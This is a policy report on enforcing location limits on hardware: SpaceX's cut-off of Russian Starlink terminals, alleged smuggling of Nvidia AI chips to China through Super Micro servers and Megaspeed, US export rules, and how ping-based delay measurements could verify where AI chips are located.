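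Militarnyi's *In Ukraine, Starlink Data Traffic Drops 75% After Russian Army Disconnection* cites Doug Madory, an internet analyst at the network-monitoring software company Kentik. Figures from Cloudflare, a web security and delivery company, also show a sharp drop on 4 February. SpaceX had blocked most Russian terminals by 5 February, according to RBC-Ukraine.

Russian terminals may not account for the whole 75%, since Ukrainians had more of the unverified ones. The Ukrainian military reported only minor interruptions for "some users", but Serhiy Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian military communications expert, said soldiers who had not submitted their private terminals were having problems. A list of this kind blocks every terminal that is not on it, so the legitimate users it blocks early on are mostly people who have not yet registered. If one in twenty of Ukraine's 200,000 terminals missed the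 first update, 10,000 legitimate terminals would have lost service, comparable to the thousands in Russian hands.

RBC-Ukraine's *Starlink outage hits Russian assaults* (2026) reported that Ukraine's General Staff had counted 56 Russian assaults by 4 p.m. on 5 February, fewer than usual for that hour. The count covers only part of one day and comes from one side in the war. Ukrainian forces then retook more than 200 square kilometres in less than a week, which The Insider's *No connection* called their most successful offensive since summer 2023. CEPA's *Ukraine Battles the Russian Satellite Menace* treats the Starlink shutdown as one factor in Russia's losses, which seems fair because an offensive depends on much besides the enemy's internet access.

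### Russian terminals under Ukrainian names

Once SpaceX enforced the list, a Russian unit needed a Ukrainian to register its terminal. Ukraine's 256th Cyber Assault Division said it tricked some units by promoting Telegram channels that offered to put their terminals on the list, and that it collected data on 2,420 terminals, including their exact locations. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russian troops in Ukraine tricked into revealing battlefield locations* (2026) adds that the Russians paid $5,870 in total, or about $2.40 per terminal, so most of them probably paid nothing. If the division's figure is right and includes few duplicates, Russian forces had lost the use of at least roughly 2,420 terminals.

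Another 31 Ukrainians approached the fake service with offers to help the Russians. Russian forces also threatened the families of prisoners of war to make them register terminals. The Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) has since announced a series of arrests. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s security service breaks up two schemes registering Starlink terminals for Russia* (2026) covers most of them, and the Kyiv Independent's *SBU detains alleged Russian agent accused of registering 27 Starlink terminals* (2026) covers the case of 18 August. All of these are allegations.

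| Announced in 2026 | Place | What the SBU alleges |
|---|---|---|
| February | Odesa region | A couple agreed to register terminals for $30 each |
| Late June | Not given | Eight people registered terminals in their own names and passed the credentials to Russian handlers |
| 24 July | Kyiv | A network activated 76 terminals with forged passports and a postal worker's help |
| 25 July | Dnipro | One man registered more than 1,000 terminals |
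| 10 August | Dnipro and Zhytomyr | Three people ran two schemes, partly through paid front persons |
| 18 August | Izium | One person registered 27 terminals |

Many of the registrations went through post offices. Ukraine had opened these to civilian applicants as an alternative to the service centres, according to *Starlink verification is now available at Nova Poshta and Ukrposhta branches*. The Dnipro suspect used the personal data of straw buyers who lent their names to the scheme, according to the Security Service of Ukraine's *SSU detains russian agent in Dnipro*. At $30 each, a thousand registrations would have cost Russia about $30,000. The suspect faces up to 12 years in prison.

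Accounts of the Kyiv case differ on whether the postal worker knew what was going on. Euromaidan Press calls the worker unwitting, while the Security Service of Ukraine's *SSU has exposed two russian collaborators* says the agents secretly enlisted an employee who helped them get round the verification rules. If the second account is right, the worker was an insider at the organisation doing the checks.

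The SBU blocked the terminals in the Dnipro case but did not say how long they had been working. That one scheme accounts for about nine-tenths of the terminals in the three cases with a published count. As with laptop farms, smaller schemes may be harder to notice, and nobody has published an estimate of how many remain. SpaceX's location data could help find them, because a terminal that a civilian registered in Dnipro should not be operating from a Russian position. A Ukrainian unit's terminal might be there legitimately, for example on a drone, so someone would have to check who is using a terminal as well as where it is.

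Russia has also sped up work on its own satellite network, Rassvet. The Institute for the Study of War judged in *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, August 31, 2026* (2026) that Russia would struggle to match Starlink without many more successful launches, but that even limited windows of connection could help it strike more precisely. By November, Ukrainian military intelligence said Russia was already using Rassvet for military communications over Ukraine, according to *Russia using own version of Starlink for military comms over Ukraine* (Flynn, 2026).

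### Scam compounds in Myanmar

SpaceX had an easier problem in Myanmar, where Starlink has no licence. Criminal groups there run walled compounds whose workers, some of them trafficked, defraud people online. SpaceX almost certainly noticed Starlink's growth there. Before February 2025 Starlink carried too little traffic to register among the country's internet providers, but it ranked first every day from 3 July to 1 October, according to an AFP report in Tuoi Tre News, *SpaceX cuts off 2,500 Starlink devices at Myanmar scam centers*.

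In October 2025 Myanmar's military raided KK Park, one of the largest scam compounds, and seized 30 terminals. Independent analysts had documented thousands there. On 21 October Lauren Dreyer, a Starlink vice-president, announced that SpaceX had "proactively identified and disabled" more than 2,500 terminals near suspected scam centres. This remote shutdown affected over 80 times as many terminals as the raid.

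Dreyer's phrase "in the vicinity" suggests that SpaceX chose the terminals mainly by location. Location was a reasonable guide to who held them, because the compounds stayed in one place and no allied army was using Starlink nearby, though some neighbours may have lost their connections too. The main delay was probably in deciding to act. The Record's *SpaceX disables more than 2,000 Starlink devices used in Myanmar scam compounds* reported that it was unclear when SpaceX had cut the terminals off, so Dreyer's claim that SpaceX acted "proactively" is hard to check. Congress's Joint Economic Committee began investigating Starlink's role the same month.

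In November the US Justice Department issued seizure warrants for terminals at a series of compounds and indicated that SpaceX should disable them, which suggests that some were still working after the October shutdown. *Lifeline or Liability?*, from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, judged that Starlink had "responded minimally" to the pressure.

### Who controls the switch

In October 2026 the speed limits affected Ukraine's own forces. According to Kirill Lyukov of the Serhiy Prytula Charitable Foundation, quoted in Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026), ordinary terminals in Ukraine had been losing their connection above an average speed of about 70 kilometres an hour since the Russian cut-off. The limit did not apply to the special accounts that Ukrainian military users had on Starshield, the military version of Starlink.

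On 14 October those accounts also began to lose their connection, at speeds between 72 and 161 kilometres an hour depending on the unit and the drone. Oko Gora, a project that counts strikes from public sources, recorded 71% fewer hits on Russian equipment that day than its daily average for the previous month. One commander said his unit lost more than $1 million worth of drones in the first night. The timing and the units' own reports both suggest that the restrictions caused the drop in hits, though a one-day count can vary for other reasons.

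It is still unclear who ordered the restrictions. Meduza's *Order to restrict Starlink’s operations in Ukraine came from White House* (2026) reports that unnamed sources told Reuters the order came from the White House. Sources who spoke to Axios denied that the administration was involved. Elon Musk, who heads SpaceX, said US authorities own and control Starshield. Lyukov thought political pressure was possible but did not rule out a software fault.

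The restrictions ended on 24 October, according to Kuragina. On 12 November President Zelensky said that a speed limit of 161 kilometres an hour was in force along the whole front and in occupied territory. He said the limit kept Ukrainian interceptors from catching Russia's jet-powered drones (Meduza, *Zelensky says Starshield again being restricted at the front*, 2026). Ukraine had helped build the controls that cut off the Russians, but its own forces relied on an exemption that someone else controlled.

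### A chip can work without its maker

SpaceX can enforce a list of approved terminals without finding smuggled dishes or proving who owns them, because an unlisted terminal cannot reach the internet. But an AI chip does its calculations inside the data centre and can keep working without contacting its maker. If a chip stops responding to location checks, the maker cannot tell whether the owner has smuggled it, put it in storage or moved it to a closed network, and the chip may still be training a model.

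A list of approved chips would therefore be much less effective. The maker could deny unlisted chips repairs or software updates, but the owner might manage without them. The maker would have to build in a remote shut-off to get the kind of power SpaceX has, and that goes further than the location checks in the proposed Chip Security Act. Foreign buyers would then worry, as Ukraine does, that somebody in Washington or at the company might restrict hardware they were using lawfully.

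Chips would be easier to geofence than terminals in one respect, because national borders rarely move and a chip's maker would seldom have to tell friend from enemy a few kilometres apart. But smugglers can still use front companies to buy chips through resellers in permitted countries, and a correct location there would not show whom the buyer was working for.

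## How restricted AI chips reach China

An AI chip usually changes hands several times before anyone uses it, and each sale gives smugglers an opportunity, according to Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. He also told Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that American companies design most of these chips but have them made abroad, which makes it harder for US police to notice a diversion or step in.

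*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how AI chips reach customers. Some customers buy directly from the designer, usually Nvidia, and others buy from companies that build the chips into servers. A few large distributors also sell to a worldwide network of small resellers, who deal with the final customer. Chips can be diverted at every stage.

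| Stage | Who is involved | How diversion occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | Nvidia | The buyer hides who controls it |
| Server maker | Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo and others | Staff or customers lie about the end user |
| Distributor and reseller | TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and many small firms | A reseller ships the chips on without a licence |
| User | Data centres and cloud companies | The owner moves the machines after delivery |

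Nvidia and the server makers are not liable for what a reseller does unless they had "knowledge" that it intended to divert the chips. They must ask questions when there is a warning sign, and BIS guidance forbids them to avoid learning the answers. Foreign resellers must also obey US export rules, but American investigators often need another government's help to see the resellers' records.

### The Super Micro indictment

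On 19 March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment accusing three men of diverting servers to China. The U.S. Department of Justice's announcement, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, does not name the manufacturer. Super Micro identified itself as the manufacturer the same day in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) and noted that it was not a defendant.

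Yih-Shyan Liaw co-founded the company, sat on its board and headed business development. Ruei-Tsang Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Agents arrested Liaw and Sun, while Chang remained a fugitive. All three are presumed innocent, and what follows is the prosecutors' account.

Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They told executives at a Southeast Asian firm, which the indictment calls Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States and sent them through Taiwan to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China. To get the orders past Super Micro's compliance staff, the defendants and Company-1 produced false documents naming Company-1 as the end user.

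Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth reached China between late April and mid-May 2025, but they give no firm figure for the rest. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that the $2.5 billion worth of servers contained about 80,000 chips. At the same average price, the $510 million worth contained roughly 16,000. The indictment also says that most of the servers Company-1 ordered went to China, so Epoch assumed that between half and all of them did.

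The defendants hid the fact that servers were missing by staging thousands of dummies, which were non-working replicas. In August 2025 Super Micro's auditors visited a warehouse that held some of the dummies. Later the Commerce Department, of which BIS is part, arranged its own inspection. Sun and another broker prepared for it by unpacking dummies, using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers, and repacking the dummies in Super Micro boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them doing this.

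Avellar and Grunewald add that, while the inspectors were there, one defendant posed as an assistant at a local law firm that worked for the facility. They advise inspectors to check the credentials of everyone who meets them, look for signs that somebody has moved a sticker, and test that the equipment works. Testing the equipment would have exposed the dummies at once. An owner can alter the evidence that a serial number sticker provides, much as a user can alter the coordinates a browser sends to a betting site.

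BIS stopped Super Micro's shipments to Company-1 long before the indictment became public, according to Epoch AI. Each defendant faces up to 20 years in prison for conspiring to break export-control law, and up to five years on each of two other conspiracy counts.

Other cases involve less elaborate deception. Fortune (2026) described court records in which one of three people accused of conspiring to smuggle chips tells another, "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA", and asks for lines about the destination to be deleted. Those accusations were also unproven, and prosecutors had until June 2026 to decide on formal charges.

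### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, was reportedly the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia. It is suspected of diverting chips because of its ownership, what Nvidia saw in Megaspeed's data centres, and reporting by Bloomberg and the New York Times. No court has found that it did so.

In October 2023 the United States extended its ban on advanced chip sales to cover companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. About three weeks later, a holding company owned by Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive, transferred Megaspeed to a new Singapore company. Four days later, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. Chris McGuire, who favours tighter controls, describes this sequence in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026), citing the Times.

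At that point Megaspeed had no customers and no experience of running data centres. It ended 2023 with $5.7 million in cash. The Chinese technology company Alibaba then committed to become its main customer, and lenders and investors provided billions of dollars for chips. Suppliers didn't need a licence because Megaspeed was Singaporean on paper.

Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, by November 2025, according to Bloomberg figures that Epoch AI quotes. When Nvidia inspected Megaspeed's sites, it found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips. The other 50,000 or so may have gone to China, but they may also have been in storage, in transit or at another site. Epoch's model therefore allows for Megaspeed having diverted no chips.

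Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reported that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators inspectors had the impression Megaspeed "did not want us to look at some of the boxes". Other companies reportedly kept supplying Megaspeed. McGuire suggests one may have been Aivres, the American affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker under US trade restrictions. Companies can sell chips to Aivres without a licence because US controls do not cover sales to Chinese firms inside the United States.

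The affair became a political crisis in autumn 2026. *How the NY Times broke its NVIDIA story* (Roush, 2026) reports that the Times first wrote about Jensen Huang's social contacts with Alice Huang in October 2025, and that its later reporting led to his resignation. He soon returned to the job. Megaspeed said that Alice Huang had left in 2025 and that outside lawyers were leading an internal investigation (PBS News, *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025 as company conducts internal probe*, 2026). US intelligence officials reportedly suspect her of ties to Chinese intelligence. Jensen Huang testified that he had not believed she was a spy and had never given her confidential information.

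A location check would help with only some of these suspicions. It could show that chips had left Malaysia for China, but not who controlled Megaspeed. If people in China secretly controlled the company, its suppliers needed a licence for every restricted chip they sold it, including those that never left Malaysia. *Covert Compute* (Kondi 2026), a report for the research group C4ADS, found a network of owners who "may have ties" to China. Alibaba could also use Megaspeed's chips over the internet without moving any of them, and such remote use was generally lawful at the time.

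### Nvidia's position

Huang answered House members' questions behind closed doors on 1 December and testified to the Senate Banking Committee two days later. He acknowledged that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". In his prepared testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said he believed Nvidia had sold no restricted chips to customers it thought were sending them to China or would do so. He said he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that Nvidia was still investigating.

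Huang argued that smuggling is too complex for any company to stop alone and asked for a partnership between industry and government. He pointed to Nvidia's export-control team, a new chief compliance officer, a board committee on national security, and Fleet Intelligence, a technology Nvidia has deployed to help detect smuggling. When Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of misleading the public with earlier statements that Nvidia had found no evidence of diversion, he denied that they were lies.

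Huang's testimony concerns what Nvidia believed, but under the law it also matters whether a seller ignored warning signs. The Times concluded on 1 December that Nvidia had repeatedly overlooked signs that its technology was reaching China, according to Raw Story's *Scathing new report on Trump-backed tech CEO dubbed 'massive national security scandal'* (2026). McGuire called the affair at least a "massive compliance failure", but left investigators to determine what Nvidia knew. He also noted that Huang did not tell senators how many chips had gone to Megaspeed.

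### How many chips

CSET's interview with Feldgoise cites an estimate that smugglers moved over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI compares estimates published by three research groups. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, estimated the total for 2024, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended that estimate to 2025. Because newer chips are much faster, the estimates also give the totals as the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power.

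| Estimate | Period | Chips (90% range) | H100 equivalents (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 378,000 (191,000 to 1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 466,000 (211,000 to 1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

The estimates are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch modelled half of its method on CNAS's, so their agreement is weaker support than it would be if each had been made separately.

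Epoch combined two estimates of how many chips were smuggled into China. The first starts with indictments and news investigations, which allege that about 282,000 H100 equivalents were diverted. Epoch lowered this figure because some allegations may be false or overstated, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells. Reporters had found between 70 and 100 sellers in 2024, and Epoch assumed each sold between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year, with a higher upper limit for part of 2025.

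The accusations involving Super Micro and Megaspeed account for about nine-tenths of the alleged total, so the first calculation would change a great deal if either proved badly wrong. Epoch cites a plea deal for only one case on its list. That case, involving a company called Hao Global, covered 1,776 chips, or 0.6% of the total.

The adjustment for unnoticed smuggling is even less certain. Epoch assumed that investigators and journalists had detected about 25% of the diverted computing power, with a plausible range of 10% to 80% in its main text and 10% to 60% in a note. It took the 25% figure partly from research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. If the known cases delivered 200,000 H100 equivalents, the total would be 250,000 at a detection rate of 80% and two million at 10%.

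Epoch's total assumes a detection rate, so it can't show how good enforcement is. The estimate based on counting sellers does not depend on that assumption and gives about 700,000 H100 equivalents, with a range from 230,000 to 2.3 million. Even if every allegation is true, the known cases could be anything from an eighth of the total to nearly all of it.

Kondi counted only chips that appeared by name in public records. Chinese government records showed universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were part of larger contracts that went through companies without the proper credentials. Trade data showed 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, passing through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Kondi also described a third pathway, hidden corporate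 ownership, using Megaspeed as the example.

The first two pathways total $15.1 million, about 3% of what prosecutors say left through Company-1 in a few weeks. The difference probably reflects gaps in the records more than the size of each route, since someone who repacks servers in unmarked boxes is unlikely to describe them accurately to customs. Kondi says the findings almost certainly understate the trade.

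Import totals are also hard to interpret. Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025* cites Taiwanese data showing that Malaysia imported $2.74 billion worth of graphics processors, a category that includes Nvidia's AI chips, in April 2025. Malaysia has large data centres of its own, so the increase alone does not show how many chips went on to China.

Smuggling has grown faster than researchers expected. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) gave a rough estimate of hundreds of controlled chips, or perhaps a few thousand, reaching China that year. Its central forecast was that a determined effort could bring in thousands to tens of thousands a year, although its simulations ran as high as hundreds of thousands. The later CNAS estimate for 2024 was well above the central forecast.

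### Prices and middlemen

Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so dealers there can advertise. Epoch AI says smuggled chips may sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. In one case it lists, about 2,000 chips worth $50 million sold for $103 million, or roughly $26,500 more per chip. In another, 4,800 chips worth $180 million sold for $230 million, or about $10,400 more per chip. These gross margins also have to cover brokers, shipping and false paperwork.

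Smugglers can therefore spend much more on evasion than a streaming customer with a $13 VPN. At the lower markup, a 2,000-chip order leaves about $21 million for costs and profit. A check that adds a few hundred dollars to the cost of smuggling each chip will reduce the profit but probably not stop the trade.

Changes in the rules also affect demand. Nvidia designed the H20 chip to comply with earlier limits on sales to China, but in April 2025 the United States began requiring a licence to sell it there. The Financial Times reported that smugglers brought more than $1 billion worth of AI chips into China between then and July, when Washington lifted the restriction. One seller reportedly handled almost $400 million of this.

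Every known diversion case that Epoch examined went through middlemen. Epoch does not say how many of them were shell companies, which exist mainly to hide the real buyer, or how many schemes had help from an insider. But the Super Micro case, in which prosecutors accuse two of the company's managers, makes up half of the alleged volume in Epoch's list. If the charges hold, insiders helped move a large share of the chips known to have been diverted, even though they appear in few cases.

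### What BIS can check

BIS finds diversion through trade and licensing data, intelligence, tips from industry, companies' own disclosures and visits to buyers abroad. According to CNAS, it made about 1,000 such visits in 2021 for all the goods it controls, about nine in ten of them after delivery. Avellar and Grunewald describe the agency's budget as relatively small and its technology as outdated. They think the $450 million that the Trump administration has requested for BIS in fiscal year 2027 would still be too little.

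BIS could discover large-scale smuggling by inspecting a small random sample of chips. If smugglers have diverted *N* chips out of a stock of *S*, and inspectors demand to see chips chosen at random from a register of owners, the chance that *n* inspections find none of the diverted chips is (1 − *N*/*S*)ⁿ. CNAS calculated that with 10,000 chips diverted from a million, 229 inspections would give a 90% chance of finding at least one.

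This assumes that inspectors always recognise a missing chip. If smugglers can fool them nine times out of ten, with a dummy chip or a false serial number, reaching the same confidence takes about 2,300 inspections. The calculation also depends on a register of where each chip should be, which BIS did not have when CNAS proposed one in 2023.

### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can also use restricted chips without importing them, by renting time on machines in another country. The chip stays in a permitted place while somebody elsewhere uses it, like a computer in a laptop farm. The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, planning to build AI models in data centres there and take the models home. Malaysia's trade ministry said it was checking whether anyone had broken local law (Fortune, 2025). Epoch AI excludes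 such rentals from its smuggling estimates because US rules generally allowed them.

That changed on 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if the supplier knows the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The same applies if a data centre starts serving such customers after the chips arrive. The bureau decides applications case by case.

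Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's client guide, gives the rule's threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, or roughly 760 H100s. This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. Operators must count linked data centres together if they share work as a single system. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts a website shows each user.

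Data centres that already provide this much power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or face possible export restrictions.

The rule also requires a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. Being registered in Singapore would no longer be enough for a new company, as Megaspeed was in 2023, to receive chips without a licence.

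BIS, which has to enforce the rule, said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). A Council on Foreign Relations fellow said they had never seen a BIS rule written outside BIS (Stan, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, 2026).

Enforcement will depend on knowing who the customers are. The rule requires data centres and exporters to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners, but a Chinese company can use a front company to rent as well as to buy. McGuire welcomed the rule but in December still listed sales to Chinese firms inside the United States as a gap.

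## Locating a chip by signal delay

The brokers in the Super Micro case allegedly used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers from one server to another. Ping-based location verification relies on a secret key inside the chip and the time a signal takes to reach the chip and return, both of which are harder to fake than a sticker.

Satellite positioning would be more precise than signal delay, but its signals often can't get through a data centre's walls, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) noted. The signals are also easy to imitate. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites an experiment in which University of Texas researchers used false signals to steer an $80 million yacht off course without its instruments showing anything wrong.

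### How a chip shows that it is nearby

1. A landmark server, a trusted machine at a known place, sends the chip a challenge containing a fresh random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends the signature back.
3. The server records how long the reply took and checks that the signature came from the right chip.
4. The operator converts the time into the greatest distance the signal could have covered, and draws a circle of that radius around the server.
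5. Other landmark servers do the same. The chip must be somewhere inside all the circles.

The random number prevents the owner from preparing an answer in advance, and the signature (the attestation step) shows which chip answered. Together they block the VPN workaround that succeeds on streaming services. A VPN server close to the landmark could answer an ordinary ping quickly, but it cannot sign the challenge. It has to forward the challenge to the chip and wait for the reply, which increases the measured time.

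The greatest possible distance is

*d* ≤ *v* × (*t* − *p*) ÷ 2

where *v* is the speed of the signal, *t* is the round-trip time and *p* is the time the chip spends computing its reply. The division by two is there because the signal travels both ways. In optical fibre *v* is about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that takes 10 milliseconds after subtracting the computing time puts the chip within 1,000 kilometres of the server.

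Suppose an exporter ships chips to Malaysia and uses a landmark server in Singapore to check their location. A chip in Shenzhen, a Chinese technology centre about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 26 milliseconds to reply. A chip on the island of Hainan, the nearest part of China at about 2,000 kilometres, would need at least 20 milliseconds, so any faster reply rules out the whole country. A slower reply does not show that the chip is in China, because a congested network in Malaysia could cause the same delay.

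IAPS worked through a similar case with real ping times. A signal between a chip in Tokyo and a server in Osaka would take an average of 4.665 milliseconds each way, so the chip must be within 933 kilometres of Osaka, which excludes China. For a chip in Shanghai, the figure was 24.24 milliseconds each way, which puts the chip within 4,848 kilometres of Osaka. That area includes Shanghai and all of Japan, so a regulator could conclude only that it should look into the chip further.

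One small circle can be enough to show that a chip is not in a barred country, but locating the chip takes several. In an example from *How to Catch when Proxies Lie* (Weinberg, Cho and colleagues, 2018), a machine within 500 kilometres of Bourges in France, 500 kilometres of Cromer in England and 800 kilometres of Randers in Denmark must be roughly in Belgium.

The number of landmarks needed depends on how close the permitted places are to the barred ones. IAPS thought several dozen would probably cover the world. North America, Africa and Australia would need only a few each, while some parts of Asia and Eastern Europe would need one for each major city or subregion. Seoul is about 600 kilometres from Qingdao, China, so a chip in Seoul has to respond to a local landmark in under 6 milliseconds to show that it is not in Qingdao, compared with the 20 milliseconds allowed for the Malaysian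 chip to show that it was not in China.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the precision of ping-based tracking as relatively low. Low precision matters less for export controls than it would for gambling, because an export regulator usually needs to know only which country a chip is in. A rudimentary version of this tracking already works on Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Avellar and Grunewald.

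### Tests on VPN servers and rented chips

The largest tests of delay-based location have been on VPN companies' servers. Zachary Weinberg, then a doctoral student, was using a VPN server advertised as being in Saudi Arabia to see what internet users there could reach. According to Carnegie Mellon University, he tried to open a gambling site and did not get the notice that Saudi users see, because the server was in Germany.

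Weinberg and colleagues then tested 2,269 servers from seven VPN companies that together claimed to cover 222 countries and territories. About 90% of the servers did not respond to pings, so the team timed traffic sent through each server to landmarks at known locations, then subtracted the time it took to travel between their own computer in Frankfurt and the server.

| Advertised country | Servers | Share |
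|---|---|---|
| Credible | 989 | 44% |
| Uncertain | 642 | 28% |
| False | 638 | 28% |

Of the 638 servers with false locations, 401 were not on the advertised continent. Many of the servers were in countries such as Germany, the Netherlands and the United States, where hosting is cheap and reliable.

The team used lists of data centres and records of who owned each network address to settle 353 doubtful cases. For example, one server's possible region covered parts of both Chile and Argentina, but the only known data centres in it were in Chile. The same approach should work for AI chips, since a large group of them needs a building with a lot of power and cooling.

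In *ICLab*, Akhavan Niaki, Cho and colleagues (2019) used a simpler test to choose VPN servers for measuring internet censorship. The VPN companies they used advertised servers in 216 countries, but the test confirmed locations in only 55. They assumed that signals travel no faster than 153 kilometres per millisecond over long distances, and rejected a server if its replies came back too fast for the advertised country. This deliberately cautious assumption led them to reject about 10% more servers than Weinberg's method did, and they said that some of those might have been usable. The advertised locations in the other 161 countries are therefore unconfirmed, but not necessarily false.

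These companies had misled customers and location databases but had little reason to expect anyone to time their servers. The results show that measuring delay exposes false locations when nobody is trying to disguise the delay.

Two researchers at Turkish universities have since tried the method on rented AI chips. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, used RIPE Atlas's public measuring devices as landmarks. With 169 of them, they placed an Nvidia B200 within 44 kilometres of the data centre its provider named, and with 167 they placed an older V100 within 270 kilometres. They also checked the measurements against 11 decoy sites for each chip and rejected every decoy.

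The results depended heavily on how close the nearest landmark was. One landmark got an answer from the B200's machine in 0.79 milliseconds, which put the machine within 79 kilometres of that landmark. The nearest usable landmark to the V100 placed it within 298 kilometres. In an earlier run, on a machine in Sofia, only 30 landmarks responded, and the smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 kilometres. That run ruled out New York and Tokyo as the machine's location, but not Reykjavik.

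One of the 169 devices in the B200 test reported a reply faster than was physically possible from its registered location. The Alpays discarded the reply because it disagreed with all the others. The cause was presumably an honest error in the device's registration, but a system that accepted any single fast reply as proof would have gotten the chip's location badly wrong.

The decoys in the Sofia run were mostly on other continents. If the later runs used similar decoys, rejecting all 11 was much easier than distinguishing two sites on either side of a border. The providers also had no known reason to cheat.

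### Can a chip be made to look closer?

GeoComply and the American Security Fund wrote in their paper on the Chip Security Act that adding delay can make a chip look further away, but that "it is physically impossible to make a chip appear closer". GeoComply hopes to sell the location checks, so the claim deserves some scrutiny.

A chip in Shenzhen cannot reply to a server in Singapore in 5 milliseconds, because no signal can make the round trip that quickly. The shortest possible reply takes 26 milliseconds through optical fibre. Radio signals through air travel about one and a half times as fast, which would cut the minimum to about 17 milliseconds.

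Choosing a speed for the formula is difficult because internet traffic seldom takes the shortest route. IAPS describes a message from Moscow to New York that passed through Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki, and covered 11,050 kilometres instead of 7,500. Round trips from Seoul to Shanghai averaged about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than those from Seoul to Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. If the operator assumes the speed of light in fibre, a 356-millisecond round trip gives a circle that covers the whole planet.

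An operator who wants smaller circles can measure how fast traffic usually travels and use that speed instead. For one landmark in Weinberg's study, the speed fitted to the fastest traffic was only 93.5 kilometres per millisecond. The choice of speed greatly changes the maximum distance that a 10-millisecond reply appears to prove.

| Speed in the formula | Basis | Radius for a 10 ms reply |
|---|---|---|
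| 300 km per ms | Light in a vacuum | 1,500 km |
| 200 km per ms | Light in optical fibre | 1,000 km |
| 153 km per ms | Akhavan Niaki and colleagues' limit for long distances | 765 km |
| 93.5 km per ms | Fastest traffic at one of Weinberg and colleagues' landmarks | about 470 km |

Using the lowest speed, the operator would conclude that the chip was within 470 kilometres. But a chip with an unusually direct connection could produce the same delay from 1,000 kilometres away without breaking any law of physics. The 153-kilometre limit was cautious for censorship research, where the danger was accepting a server in the wrong country, but it would be lenient for chips because it makes the circle around a landmark too small.

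Weinberg and colleagues found this problem even when nobody was cheating. They tried four methods on 190 computers whose owners had reported their locations. The simplest method, which relied on the fastest replies, gave a region that contained the true location for 90% of the computers. Two of the more elaborate methods missed about half, probably because they estimated distance from ordinary delays and so underestimated how far a signal could have gone. The team then changed the simplest method to allow for faster travel, and its regions contained every computer.

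Using the speed of light in a vacuum would remove this weakness, but it would also stop many honest owners from proving that their chips are in a permitted place. IAPS estimated from experiments with real ping times that many chips, perhaps more than half, would fail the test.

Operators also make the location check less precise when they accept slow replies, because each extra 10 milliseconds allows a chip to be up to 1,000 kilometres farther away. Kuala Lumpur is about 300 kilometres from Singapore, so a signal needs at least 3 milliseconds for the round trip. If congestion sometimes adds 10 milliseconds and the operator accepts replies of up to 13, any chip within 1,300 kilometres of Singapore can pass. That limit is acceptable for checking chips in Malaysia because it still excludes China, but in Seoul it would allow chips in Qingdao to pass.

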